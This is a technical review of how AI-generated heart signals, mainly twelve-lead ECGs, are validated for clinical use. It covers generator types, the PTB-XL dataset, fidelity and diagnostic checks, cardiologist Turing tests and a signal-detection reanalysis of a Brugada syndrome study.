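# Validating AI-generated physiological signals for clinical use: expert Turing tests, fidelity metrics and diagnostic checks

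## Synthetic heart signals and the claims made for them

A synthetic physiological signal is a computer-made trace that imitates a measurement of the body. Most of the research concerns the electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second voltage recording that hospitals take from patients who have chest pain or palpitations or are due to have surgery. The software that makes the trace, called the generator, may be a neural network trained on thousands of real recordings or a physical simulation of a heart inside a chest. Researchers use synthetic signals to train diagnostic software, to share data without releasing patients' own recordings, to teach, and to fill in recordings that a patient never had.

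All of these uses depend on the signal being clinically valid, which researchers test in different ways. Some ask cardiologists to pick out the artificial traces or make diagnoses from them. Others compute distances between real and generated signals, or train a classifier on generated signals and test it on signals from real patients. These tests can give conflicting results for the same generator because they measure different properties.

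### What an ECG records

Heart muscle contracts when an electrical change called depolarisation sweeps through it, then resets (repolarisation) before the next beat. Electrodes on the skin pick up the resulting voltages, which are on the order of a millivolt, and each heartbeat produces a regular sequence of deflections. The P wave comes first, as the atria, the two upper chambers, depolarise. The QRS complex is a sharp spike that normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults and reflects depolarisation of the ventricles, the large lower chambers. It is followed by the nearly flat ST segment and then the T wave, which reflects repolarisation of the ventricles.

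Cardiologists diagnose from the shape and timing of these pieces. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives its normal range as 120 to 200 milliseconds. A longer interval means first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay in the signal from the upper to the lower chambers. A wide QRS complex can mean that one of the two conducting branches to the ventricles has failed. A raised ST segment can mean a myocardial infarction (heart attack), in which heart muscle dies from lack of blood. An old infarction may leave only a scar, which can appear as abnormal Q waves (the first downward part of the QRS complex) in neighbouring leads.

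These signs can be small. Clinicians usually start to take ST elevation seriously at about 0.1 millivolts, which is one small square on ECG paper, and the spike beside it may be ten times as tall. A generator can therefore get nearly all of a trace right and still make an error that changes the diagnosis.

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads, each a voltage difference that shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. The six chest leads (V1 to V6) cover a horizontal plane, and the six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) cover a vertical one. Cardiologists use the pattern across leads to locate damage. For example, an infarction in the lower wall of the heart shows mainly in II, III and aVF.

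The limb leads contain less information than their number suggests. They all come from three electrodes, on the right arm, the left arm and the left leg. Lead I is left arm minus right arm, lead II is left leg minus right arm, and lead III is left leg minus left arm. Each of the other three compares one electrode with the average of the remaining two. Three voltages have only two independent differences, so any two limb leads fix the other four:

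$$III = II - I$$

$$aVL = \frac{I - III}{2}, \qquad aVF = \frac{II + III}{2}, \qquad -aVR = \frac{I + II}{2}$$

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2023), in *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models*, built these relations into their generator, SSSD-ECG. It generates eight leads (the six chest leads plus I and aVF) and calculates the other four from them. Lead II, for example, is aVF plus half of lead I. A generator that produces all twelve leads separately doesn't guarantee these relations, so its limb leads can be inconsistent with one another even when each looks fine alone.

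This research also covers two other heart signals, photoplethysmography (PPG) and the phonocardiogram. PPG shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back as each pulse of blood passes, which is how a smartwatch counts heartbeats. A phonocardiogram records the heart's sounds, including the closing of the valves and any murmurs.

### A widely used collection of real recordings

Many early ECG generators produced only a short, single-lead signal, and some were trained on the older MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, according to the review *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine*. Generators of full twelve-lead ECGs now commonly use PTB-XL, a larger public dataset. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) released it in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, using recordings made on hospital devices between 1989 and 1996.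 The current version, which Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) published under the same title, contains 21,799 ten-second twelve-lead ECGs from 18,869 patients. Older papers give 21,837 ECGs because they used releases that still contained duplicates.

Each recording carries one or more of 71 standard statements about diagnosis, waveform shape or rhythm. In the current version, 9,514 recordings count as normal and 5,469 carry a diagnosis of infarction. The finer categories are very uneven, so a generator has few examples of some conditions to learn from. The 2020 release had 2,685 recordings of inferior infarction, but only 17 of posterior infarction and 14 of second-degree atrioventricular block.

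The labels have weaknesses too, and a generator inherits them. A cardiologist wrote the first report for about 67% of the recordings, and the ECG machine wrote it for 31%. Machines still misread ECGs fairly often. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found errors in 39% of automatic interpretations. The PTB-XL team also converted the wording of each report into a likelihood, such as 15% for "cannot rule out" and 100% for "consistent with". Reducing those likelihoods to yes or no removes the uncertainty they record.

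"Infarction" in PTB-XL rarely means a heart attack in progress. Among the entries for infarction stage, 3,443 are recorded as unknown and 186 as acute. A generator that uses this collection is therefore trained on many scars and undated infarctions but few acute ones.

The collection comes in ten parts, or folds, with all of a patient's recordings in the same fold. Researchers usually train on the first eight, tune on the ninth and test on the tenth. At least one person checked every recording in the last two folds, so the test labels are better than the labels the generators learn from.

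### Three ways to make a signal

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a signal. The discriminator receives real and generated signals and scores how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and the generator to produce signals that score higher. One GAN that Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff adapted for comparison uses five processing blocks to turn 1,000 random values into eight leads of 1,000 time points each. Training doesn't require the generator to produce every kind of ECG, so it may produce only a few shapes that score well. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis* (Velandia, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure, called mode collapse, among the known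 limits of GANs.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes a real ECG, $x_0$, and buries it in random noise step by step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it enters at step $t$. SSSD-ECG uses 200 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy trace, the step number and the requested diagnosis $c$, and training minimises the squared error in its estimate of the total noise $\epsilon$ mixed into the original:

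$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

The software generates a new ECG by starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until a trace is left. (Flow models, a related family, learn a continuous path from noise to signal.) No term in the formula refers to a P wave or an artery, so anything the model captures about cardiology comes from the statistics of the traces and their labels.

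Physical simulators start from anatomy. For *MedalCare-XL*, a set of 16,900 simulated ECGs, Gillette, Gsell and colleagues (2023) built models of the ventricles and torso from magnetic resonance scans of 13 healthy people. To simulate an infarction, they chose a site in the area supplied by one of three coronary arteries, made a patch of the heart wall electrically inert, and slowed conduction from 0.6 to 0.15 metres per second in a thin border around it. The software then calculated how the electrical wave would travel around the patch and what voltage each electrode would register. A separate model of the atria supplied the P wave. The team joined the atrial and ventricular signals into a beat, repeated it with slightly varying gaps to fill ten seconds, and added noise. They used statistics from real patients' ECGs to set the P wave's size relative to the spike and the time between the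 two.

The label on a simulated trace is certain because someone put the infarction into the simulation, but how closely the trace resembles a patient's depends on the quality of the physics. A GAN or diffusion model learns its waveforms from real recordings, and the main concern is whether the labels are correct.

That worry comes from conditioning, the way a learned generator receives its diagnosis. SSSD-ECG takes a list of 71 zeros and ones, one for each PTB-XL statement, and a learned transformation feeds the list into the layers of the network. During training, the list belongs to the real ECG that the network is denoising. Afterwards, the user can supply any list. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff made a synthetic copy of PTB-XL by generating a new signal from the statements attached to each real recording.

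They also tried values between zero and one, moving in stages from "normal" to "inferior infarction" while keeping the starting noise fixed, and saw an early Q wave form in lead V1. This is reasonable evidence that the labels steer the waveform, but weaker evidence that any single trace matches its label, since the label on a generated ECG only records what the user asked for.

### A realistic ECG with the wrong diagnosis

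A real ECG from a healthy person that is mislabelled "inferior infarction" would still look real to a cardiologist, and a numerical comparison with other real ECGs would show nothing unusual, even though the label is wrong. A conditional generator makes the same mistake whenever it responds too weakly to its label and returns an ordinary healthy trace.

A synthetic ECG can also look artificial but show the correct diagnosis. For example, a generator might produce a typical infarction, with the ST segment raised in the correct leads, on a perfectly smooth baseline that no living patient has. A cardiologist would immediately recognize the signal as artificial but could still read the intended diagnosis. Because realism and diagnostic correctness are separate properties, a test of one can miss a complete failure of the other.

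A generated trace that seems not to match its label is harder to judge than a misfiled recording from a real patient. Velandia and colleagues report that up to 56% of infarctions from a blocked artery may show no ST elevation, so a generated "infarction" that looks unremarkable might be a fair imitation of a real and dangerous case. Doctors could settle the matter for a patient by imaging the arteries, but a trace from a GAN or a diffusion model has no patient to examine. Researchers can instead check whether the signals generated under a label show the signs of the disease about as often, and in about as many forms, as real recordings under the same label. They need a whole collection of signals to do this, because a single trace can't establish how often or in how many forms the signs appear.

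### What each use requires

In a July 2026 viewpoint, *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, Baschet, Marque and colleagues argue that synthetic data play two roles with different standards of validity. The data can stand in statistically for a real dataset, or they can simulate cases that nobody could have observed, such as rare conditions or hypothetical treatments. This distinction is useful but a little coarse for heart signals, where it helps to separate four uses.

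The most demanding use for an individual patient is supplying a missing recording. *End-to-end non-invasive ECG signal generation from PPG signal* describes a GAN that produces an ECG from the light signal of a consumer wearable. Other systems use one ECG lead to generate the remaining eleven. *Time Reversal Fusion for ECG Reconstruction Before and After Adversarial Fine-Tuning* points out that reconstruction has to correspond to a particular recording, while ordinary generation does not. Reconstruction is safe only if the input contains the information that the output displays, and the output matches what electrodes would have recorded from that person at that moment, especially when something is wrong. If the pulse wave carries no sign of a raised ST segment, a generator trained mostly on healthy people will tend to produce a normal one, and a doctor may mistake it for a measurement.

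Synthetic heart traces have fewer requirements to meet when they are used for teaching. They don't have to correspond to real patients, and common and rare diseases can appear in whatever proportion suits the course. But a student may learn a sign from only two or three examples, so each trace must match its caption. A teaching set is small enough for a cardiologist to check every trace. It should also include untidy cases, or students will learn to recognise a disease only in its most obvious form.

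Augmentation adds generated signals to real training data, usually to enlarge a rare class. The real recordings stay in the training set, which limits the damage from flawed signals in common classes but much less so in rare ones. For example, adding 1,000 generated posterior infarctions to the 17 in PTB-XL would mean that over 98% of the training examples for that condition came from a generator trained on at most 17 real ones. If the generator has picked up a quirk of those few patients, the quirk is repeated across the 1,000 generated examples. Parise, Ceravolo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic artificial intelligence in cardiology*, name unrealistic waveforms as the main risk of augmentation. Baschet and colleagues add that more data helps only if the generator has captured the true distribution. Augmentation is safe only if the classifier does better on real patients than one trained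 on the real data alone, both on average and in the rare class.

The most ambitious use of synthetic recordings is to replace real ones. A hospital keeps its recordings private and releases a generated copy, and outside researchers train their models on the copy alone. The copy must then contain the right waveforms under the right labels, and the rare forms of each disease as well as the typical ones. It must also protect patients' privacy. A generator that memorised its training recordings and returned them unchanged would pass every test of realism and diagnosis while leaking the whole dataset. Baschet and colleagues therefore want privacy tests that imitate an attacker, for example by trying to determine whether a given person's recording was in the training set. They also note that regulators have no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patient data as evidence, and that findings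 from such data still need validation on real data.

### Scoring a diagnostic classifier

Replacement and augmentation both produce a classifier, a program that gives each ECG a score for a disease. Someone has to pick a threshold to turn that score into a decision. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. In a meta-analysis that Velandia and colleagues cite, ECGs from the Apple Watch detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 95%.

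Moving the threshold trades one against the other. For example, a classifier might give four patients with infarction the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five healthy people the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Flag scores above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

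The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. The example has 20 such pairs, and the diseased case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, it is convenient for comparing classifiers, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many infarctions the software will miss in use.

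Studies on PTB-XL often report a macro-averaged AUROC, which is the plain average of the AUROCs for each of the 71 statements. Posterior infarction therefore counts as much as a normal ECG, although the dataset has only 17 recordings of it. These are spread over ten folds, so the test fold holds perhaps two, and the AUROC for that diagnosis depends on those two recordings.

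## Can cardiologists tell real ECGs from generated ones?

In 2023, clinicians could identify most of the ECGs from a physical simulation of the heart. They have done much worse with ECGs from diffusion models and other learned generators, with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results come from tests in which experts see a mixture of recorded and generated signals and label each one as real or synthetic. Papers usually call these clinical or visual Turing tests.

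### How a test works

A research team starts by choosing the signals, usually equal numbers of real and generated ECGs. It should draw both groups at random, because hand-picked examples would show only the generator's best work. The groups also need a similar mix of diagnoses. If most of the generated ECGs showed infarctions and most of the real ones came from healthy people, a cardiologist could score well just by diagnosing them. When Gillette and colleagues tested simulated ECGs of diseased hearts, they took ten simulated and ten real examples of each of five conditions. They left out two other diseases they had simulated, because the PTB-XL dataset had no real recordings of them.

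All the signals then need the same filtering, sampling rate, lead layout and grid. Any difference in format lets readers tell real from generated ECGs without looking at the heartbeat. For example, if the real traces had 500 points per second and the generated ones had 100, a reader could look for the coarser line. Gillette and colleagues used an online viewer that drew every ECG on pink chart paper, as cardiologists see it in a clinic. For a test of photographed ECGs, Bodagh, Tun and colleagues blacked out the areas where text might appear (*GenECG*, 2025).

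Readers know that some of the signals are generated, but they shouldn't know how many. A reader who knows that the split is even can use that to settle doubtful cases, for example by answering "real" after calling half the set generated. Bodagh and colleagues withheld the proportion. *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* (2026), which used a set of clips that was one-third synthetic, also withheld it. Showing a real and a generated signal side by side generally makes flaws easier to spot than showing one signal at a time, because the reader can compare the two directly.

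The number and experience of the readers vary a lot between studies. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff had one cardiologist, while Bodagh and colleagues had eight or nine health professionals in each round. A study with a single reader can't separate the quality of the ECGs from that person's habits. Readers should work independently and preferably take part only once, since someone who has seen an earlier version may have learned what to look for.

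Scoring needs two numbers for each reader. Let $h$ be the share of generated signals that the reader calls generated, and $f$ the share of real signals that the reader wrongly calls generated. (These are sensitivity and one minus specificity, with "generated" in place of "diseased".) If the set is half real and half generated, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}$$

Accuracy is 50% whenever $h$ equals $f$. A suspicious reader who calls 80% of both groups generated scores 50%, and so does a trusting reader who calls 10% of both groups generated. Neither can tell the groups apart, but a paper that reported only how many generated ECGs passed as real would give 20% for the first reader and 90% for the second.

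Researchers also have to decide how to score blank answers. Gillette and colleagues let clinicians skip an ECG but counted each skip as an error. This lowers the score slightly, because a guess would have been right about half the time.

### ECGs from a simulated heart

Gillette and colleagues ran two tests on MedalCare-XL, their collection of simulated ECGs. The first used healthy hearts only. They drew 50 simulated ECGs at random and 50 real ones from the PTB-XL recordings labelled 100% healthy. They filtered all 100 and split them into five groups of 20. Six clinicians labelled every ECG and gave their reasons.

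The clinicians were right in 464 of 600 judgements (77.3%), so they could clearly tell real ECGs from simulated ones. They were wrong in 62 of the 300 judgements of simulated ECGs and 74 of the 300 judgements of real ones, which means they failed to recognise a real recording from a healthy person about a quarter of the time.

The clinicians gave as reasons that some simulated ECGs had a QRS complex that looked broken up, or an R wave (its upward peak) that did not propagate properly. Others had a T wave that was too spiky or that went both up and down. They also noticed that the traces lacked physiological noise, the small disturbances that come from a living, moving patient.

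The complaint about the T wave has independent support. Gillette and colleagues compared eleven timings and wave heights between healthy simulated and real ECGs, and only the height of the T wave fell outside the clinical range. This discrepancy points to a fault in the simulated physiology that only a better model of how the ventricles reset would fix.

Missing noise is a more superficial problem, but apparently hard to fix. The simulation already added electrode movement, baseline drift and motion artefacts at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 to 20 decibels, which means the heart signal had roughly 30 to 100 times the power of the noise. The added noise was likely too weak or too regular to resemble what a patient produces. Filtering may also have removed some of it before the test, but this is a less likely explanation because the real ECGs were filtered too.

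The second test used ECGs showing heart disease: infarction, left or right bundle branch block, first-degree atrioventricular block, and an enlarged left atrium. Only two cardiologists responded. They were right in 166 of 200 judgements (83%), and were wrong on 10 of 100 for simulated ECGs and 24 of 100 for real ones.

The difference between the two tests may come from the readers or the task, rather than from simulated disease being easier to spot than simulated health. Six clinicians took the first test and two took the second. Those two also had to choose a diagnosis for each ECG, which may have made them look harder at the waveform.

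Gillette and colleagues had said beforehand that they would have more confidence in using their model in place of clinical data if cardiologists could not tell its output from real recordings. The simulation failed that test both times, but readers were wrong often enough that many of the individual simulated ECGs must have looked convincing.

### ECGs from diffusion models

In the same year, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff tested their diffusion model, SSSD-ECG. They first showed a clinical and interventional cardiologist four normal ECGs: a real one from PTB-XL, one from SSSD-ECG, and one from each of two GANs. The cardiologist rejected both GAN traces for reasons including heavy interference, unevenly spaced beats, and P waves that were unclear or kept changing, but accepted the SSSD-ECG trace as real, with a well-defined P wave and only a slightly fast heart rate.

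The cardiologist also called the real ECG synthetic, citing voltage changes in leads I, III and aVF and an R wave that grew too slowly across the chest leads. That resembles one of the faults clinicians found in MedalCare-XL, but here it came from a real patient. Real ECGs contain many oddities, and a reader looking for fakes can mistake any of them for proof that the ECG was generated.

The main test had 22 pairs of ECGs, each with one real and one synthetic trace for the same set of PTB-XL statements. The same cardiologist checked whether each trace fitted its statements and then whether either trace looked synthetic. The cardiologist accepted 17 of the 22 real ECGs as real, and also 17 of the 22 synthetic ones. In the notation above, $h$ and $f$ are both 5/22, and the accuracy is 50%.

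The pair-by-pair results, which Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff published in an appendix, show how that tie came about:

| Cardiologist's verdict | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both ECGs are real | 12 |
| One is synthetic, and the choice was right | 5 |
| One is synthetic, and the choice was wrong | 5 |

The cardiologist called an ECG synthetic ten times, and nine of those times it was the one labelled B, although the synthetic trace was B in only 11 of the 22 pairs. If the cardiologist had been equally likely to choose A or B, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so it could still be chance. But if the cardiologist tended to compare the second ECG with the first and take any difference as a sign that the second was synthetic, the score would have been near 50% even if the waveforms contained usable clues. A second reader, or a different order for the same pairs, would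 have helped to settle this.

The choice of ECGs also favoured the generator. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff used the most frequent combinations of statements in PTB-XL, for which SSSD-ECG had the most training examples. Seven of the 22 pairs included the statement "normal". The test therefore can't show whether a cardiologist would accept the model's version of a rare condition such as posterior infarction.

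Both groups of traces also had 100 points per second, a fifth of the rate in MedalCare-XL. That rate cannot capture anything faster than 50 cycles per second, so the real ECGs lacked the finest notches too. The comparison was fair, but less demanding than one at 500 points per second.

In *DiffuSETS*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection, 794,372 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG. They trained DiffuSETS, a diffusion model that generates a twelve-lead ECG from a written clinical report and the patient's sex, age and heart rate. For the test, they generated a new ECG from the report and patient details of each of 50 recordings. They mixed these with real ECGs from 50 other recordings, drawn at random from the same collection, and gave them to two cardiologists.

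One cardiologist called noticeably more ECGs machine-made than the other did, but each applied the label to about as many real ECGs as generated ones. For each reader, $h$ and $f$ were therefore nearly equal, so both performed close to chance. Lai and colleagues conclude that even experienced cardiologists struggle to tell real ECGs from generated ones.

That is better evidence than the SSSD-ECG result, because two readers with different thresholds reached the same result. It would be stronger if they had also judged ECGs from a weaker generator. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff's small trial had this advantage, since the cardiologist who accepted the SSSD-ECG trace correctly rejected the two GAN traces.

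Other recent ECG tests have had similar results. In *PPGFlowECG* (2025), most of the five cardiologists had an accuracy near 50%, and one reached 65%. The three cardiologists in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* scored 52%, 44% and 44%. In *Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome* (2025), a study of an inherited heart disease, seven cardiologists with over 15 years' experience did worse than guessing. Their accuracy was 40% and 42% in two rounds, according to the summary *Synthetic ECGs for Brugada syndrome*.

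### Photographs of real signals on synthetic paper

Many hospitals still print ECGs and then scan or photograph the paper, and software that needs a digital signal can't read the resulting images. Bodagh and colleagues built GenECG to supply training images of such paper ECGs. They drew every recording in PTB-XL as a standard printout, then used the 3D graphics program Blender to place the printout on a virtual desk and photograph it. Eight paper shapes, eleven workspaces and four orientations gave 352 possible scenes. The software also randomly varied the camera and lighting and roughened the image with a bumpy texture.

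Every waveform in GenECG therefore comes from a real patient, and only the paper, the desk and the photograph are synthetic. A reader who studied the P waves and ST segments would have found real physiology in both groups, so the test could only measure whether the photograph looked real. Bodagh and colleagues acknowledge this and write that nobody yet knows whether fully synthetic ECG images are possible. Their result is often cited alongside tests of generated waveforms, but it provides no evidence about whether a GAN or a diffusion model can produce realistic ones.

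However, GenECG has the most thorough test design of the ECG studies here. Each reader saw 60 images one at a time, half rendered and half photographs of real paper ECGs, with no time limit and without knowing the proportion. Afterwards, the readers explained what had looked wrong. The team used their comments to improve the images, then repeated the test with new readers, since nobody could take part twice.

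Bodagh, Tun and colleagues (2023) had already posted the results in a preprint with the same title, which broke down the readers by role. They included consultants, who are fully trained specialists in British hospitals, and registrars, who are doctors in specialist training. The others were more junior doctors, nurses, physiologists and an advanced clinical practitioner.

| Round | Readers | Consultants and registrars | Correct answers | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
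|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 345 of 540 | 63.9% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 287 of 480 | 59.8% | 0.003 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 288 of 540 | 53.3% | 0.049 |

Accuracy fell by more than ten points, and by the third round its 95% confidence interval (48.6% to 58.1%) included 50%. The readers correctly identified 53.0% of real photographs and 53.7% of rendered ones.

The feedback probably did help, but the improved images may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the share of senior readers also fell, from seven in nine to four in nine. Most of that change, however, happened between the first two rounds. Between the second and third, the mix of readers stayed about the same and accuracy still dropped by more than six points. Medical seniority may not matter much here anyway, since spotting a computer-rendered sheet of paper depends more on noticing light and texture than on knowing cardiology.

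Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures how far the readers agreed with one another:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the average share of reader pairs who gave an image the same label, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the readers used each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bodagh and colleagues describe the final kappa of 0.049 as high variability between observers.

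A low kappa is weak evidence of realism, however, because readers who do clearly better than chance can have one too. Suppose that half the images are real and every reader has the same probability $p$ of being right about any image. Two readers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, chance agreement is one half, and the formula reduces to

$$\kappa = (2p - 1)^2$$

The first round's accuracy of 63.9% implies a kappa of only about 0.08. The measured kappa was 0.045 in that round, when readers could tell real images from generated ones, and 0.049 in the last, when they couldn't, so the main finding is the fall in accuracy.

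The readers' confidence ratings are more informative. In the second and third rounds, readers rated how sure they were of each answer on a five-point scale. The team combined each answer and its rating into a single score, then used the scores to calculate an AUROC, which here is the chance that a random real image was scored as more confidently real than a random rendered one. The AUROC was 0.565 in the second round, slightly but measurably above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.480 in the third. In the third round, readers' confident answers were no more reliable than the rest, and their most common rating was "not at all confident".

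### Does expertise help?

Generated waveforms have to convince people who know what a heartbeat should look like, so the result of a test can depend on who judges them. *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models*, a study of heart ultrasound, compared cardiologists, clinical researchers and engineers on the same images. They looked at 45 pairs of ultrasound frames and tried to pick the synthetic one in each. Another five pairs contained two real frames.

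Cardiologists chose correctly 63.7% of the time, well above chance. Clinical researchers and engineers each scored 53.3%, which guessing could easily produce. Pooling everyone would have given 56.4% and hidden the difference.

The cardiologists also agreed with one another much more than the other groups did. Their average Cohen's kappa, the two-reader version of the agreement measure, was 0.355, compared with 0.083 among the clinical researchers and −0.022 among the engineers. This suggests the cardiologists were noticing the same flaws, which the others either couldn't see or didn't recognise as flaws. A test that describes its readers only as "clinicians" or "experts" could therefore make a generator look better than it is.

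*ECGFlowCMR* (2026) describes a flow model that generates a magnetic resonance video of the beating heart from a patient's ECG. Five cardiologists (one junior, three mid-level and one senior) judged 50 generated videos and 50 real ones from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The generated videos covered coronary artery disease, diseases of the heart muscle, heart failure and healthy hearts in roughly equal numbers.

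The cardiologists' average accuracy was 51.4%. Under the same protocol, it was 58.8% for videos from an earlier generator called CardioNets. This makes the first figure more believable, because it suggests that cardiologists could detect at least some flaws in this format when the videos were worse. It isn't a very demanding control, though, because they were still wrong about two in every five of the CardioNets comparisons.

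Heart sounds have had a less demanding test. In *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*, two clinicians listened to 60 four-second clips, 40 real and 20 synthetic, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal hearts in each group. They judged whether each clip sounded like a heart or like an obvious artefact that no body would produce, but didn't have to say which clips were synthetic, so a clip could pass and still sound artificial.

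Each clinician accepted 38 of the 40 real clips (95%). One accepted 17 of the 20 synthetic clips (85%) and the other accepted 16 (80%). Compared with the real-clip baseline, the clinicians rejected synthetic clips three or four times as often. If "artefact" counts as a verdict of "generated", the earlier accuracy formula gives 55% and 57.5%, only slightly better than guessing. With so few synthetic clips, changing the verdict on one would move either figure by 2.5 points. Most of the synthetic sounds were at least plausible, but *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* leaves open whether a clinician looking for fakes would have found more.

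The table below compares the main tests. Guessing would be about 50% accurate in all of them except the heart-sound study, where participants answered a different question.

| Study | Signals | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillette and colleagues, healthy hearts | 50 simulated and 50 real ECGs | 6 clinicians | 77.3% correct |
| Gillette and colleagues, diseased hearts | 50 simulated and 50 real ECGs | 2 cardiologists | 83% correct |
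| Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff | 22 pairs, each with one generated and one real ECG | 1 cardiologist | 50% correct |
| Lai and colleagues | 50 generated and 50 real ECGs | 2 cardiologists | Each suspected real and generated ECGs about equally often |
| Bodagh and colleagues | 30 rendered and 30 real photographs, all showing real heartbeats | 8 or 9 health professionals per round | 63.9%, then 59.8%, then 53.3% correct |
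| *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models* | 45 pairs, each with one generated and one real ultrasound frame | Cardiologists, clinical researchers and engineers | 63.7% correct for cardiologists, 53.3% for each other group |
| *ECGFlowCMR* | 50 generated and 50 real heart videos | 5 cardiologists | 51.4% correct, against 58.8% for an earlier generator |
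| *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* | 20 generated and 40 real sound clips | 2 clinicians | 80% and 85% of generated clips judged plausible, against 95% of real ones |

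## What a real-or-synthetic score can prove

A score of about 50%, which papers often take as proof that experts can't tell generated ECGs from real ones, can also result from too few judgements or from a generator that copied its training data. In the second case, the readers were comparing real ECGs with real ECGs. Guessing doesn't usually produce a score well below 50%, so a score that low needs another explanation. The Brugada syndrome study is a useful example because it had the lowest average accuracy of the tests above and some of the most specialised readers.

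### Seven specialists and 2,244 ECGs

Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder that can cause sudden cardiac death. Doctors recognise it from an ECG pattern in leads V1 and V2, where the ST segment starts high and slopes down into an inverted T wave. The pattern can come and go, and the syndrome is rare, so developers have few examples for training software.

*Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome* tested whether a generator could supply more ECGs by training a GAN called Pulse2Pulse on five-minute recordings from 21 patients. That is a small training set for this network. *DeepFake electrocardiograms using generative adversarial networks are the beginning of the end* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Pulse2Pulse, trained it on 7,233 normal ECGs.

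The test collection had 2,244 ECGs, half synthetic and half from real Brugada patients. Seven cardiologists, who did not know the proportion, labelled ECGs from the collection as real or synthetic, then did so again at least two hours later. The table gives the averages across the seven cardiologists, ± the standard deviation between them.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real ECGs called real | 58% ± 25 | 58% ± 16 |
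| Synthetic ECGs called real | 78% ± 12 | 74% ± 13 |
| Accuracy | 40% ± 18 | 42% ± 13 |

The team concludes that Brugada specialists cannot distinguish the synthetic ECGs from real ones, but they never tested whether the specialists' accuracy differed from 50%. Their only significance tests compared the two rounds and found no detectable change (p = 0.71 for accuracy). This comparison bears on whether the specialists learned from the first round, not on whether the ECGs were realistic.

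### Telling the groups apart, and leaning towards "real"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a reader's ability to tell the two groups apart from a general readiness to say "real". It assumes that each ECG gives the reader an impression of realness that varies from one ECG to the next, and that the reader answers "real" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the average impressions of the two groups, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

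$$d' = z(\text{real called real}) - z(\text{synthetic called real})$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the earlier notation, d′ is $z(h) - z(f)$. A reader who can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0 at any threshold.

For the first round of the Brugada study,

$$d' = z(0.58) - z(0.78) = 0.20 - 0.77 = -0.57$$

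and for the second round it is −0.44. (These come from the average rates, which is not quite the same as averaging each reader's own d′.) For comparison, the clinicians who judged the simulated healthy hearts in MedalCare-XL had a d′ of about +1.5.

A negative d′ means that the specialists judged synthetic ECGs to be real more often than they did real ones. In the first round, the gap was 20 percentage points. If that gap is more than chance, the specialists were responding to a difference between the two groups but were wrong about which group was real.

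The readers also leaned towards answering "real". A second quantity, $c$, measures this bias. *Flowers in the Attic*, a study of how people detect faces and flowers in visual noise, defines $c$ as minus the average of the two $z$ values. A negative value means a preference for "real", and in the Brugada study $c$ was −0.49 and −0.42. Over the whole first round, the specialists called about 68% of the ECGs real.

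The team noticed this tendency and took it as a sign that the synthetic ECGs closely resembled real ones. But a general preference for answering "real" raises the acceptance rates for both real and synthetic ECGs. It can explain why the specialists missed so many synthetic ECGs, but not why they were more suspicious of the real ones.

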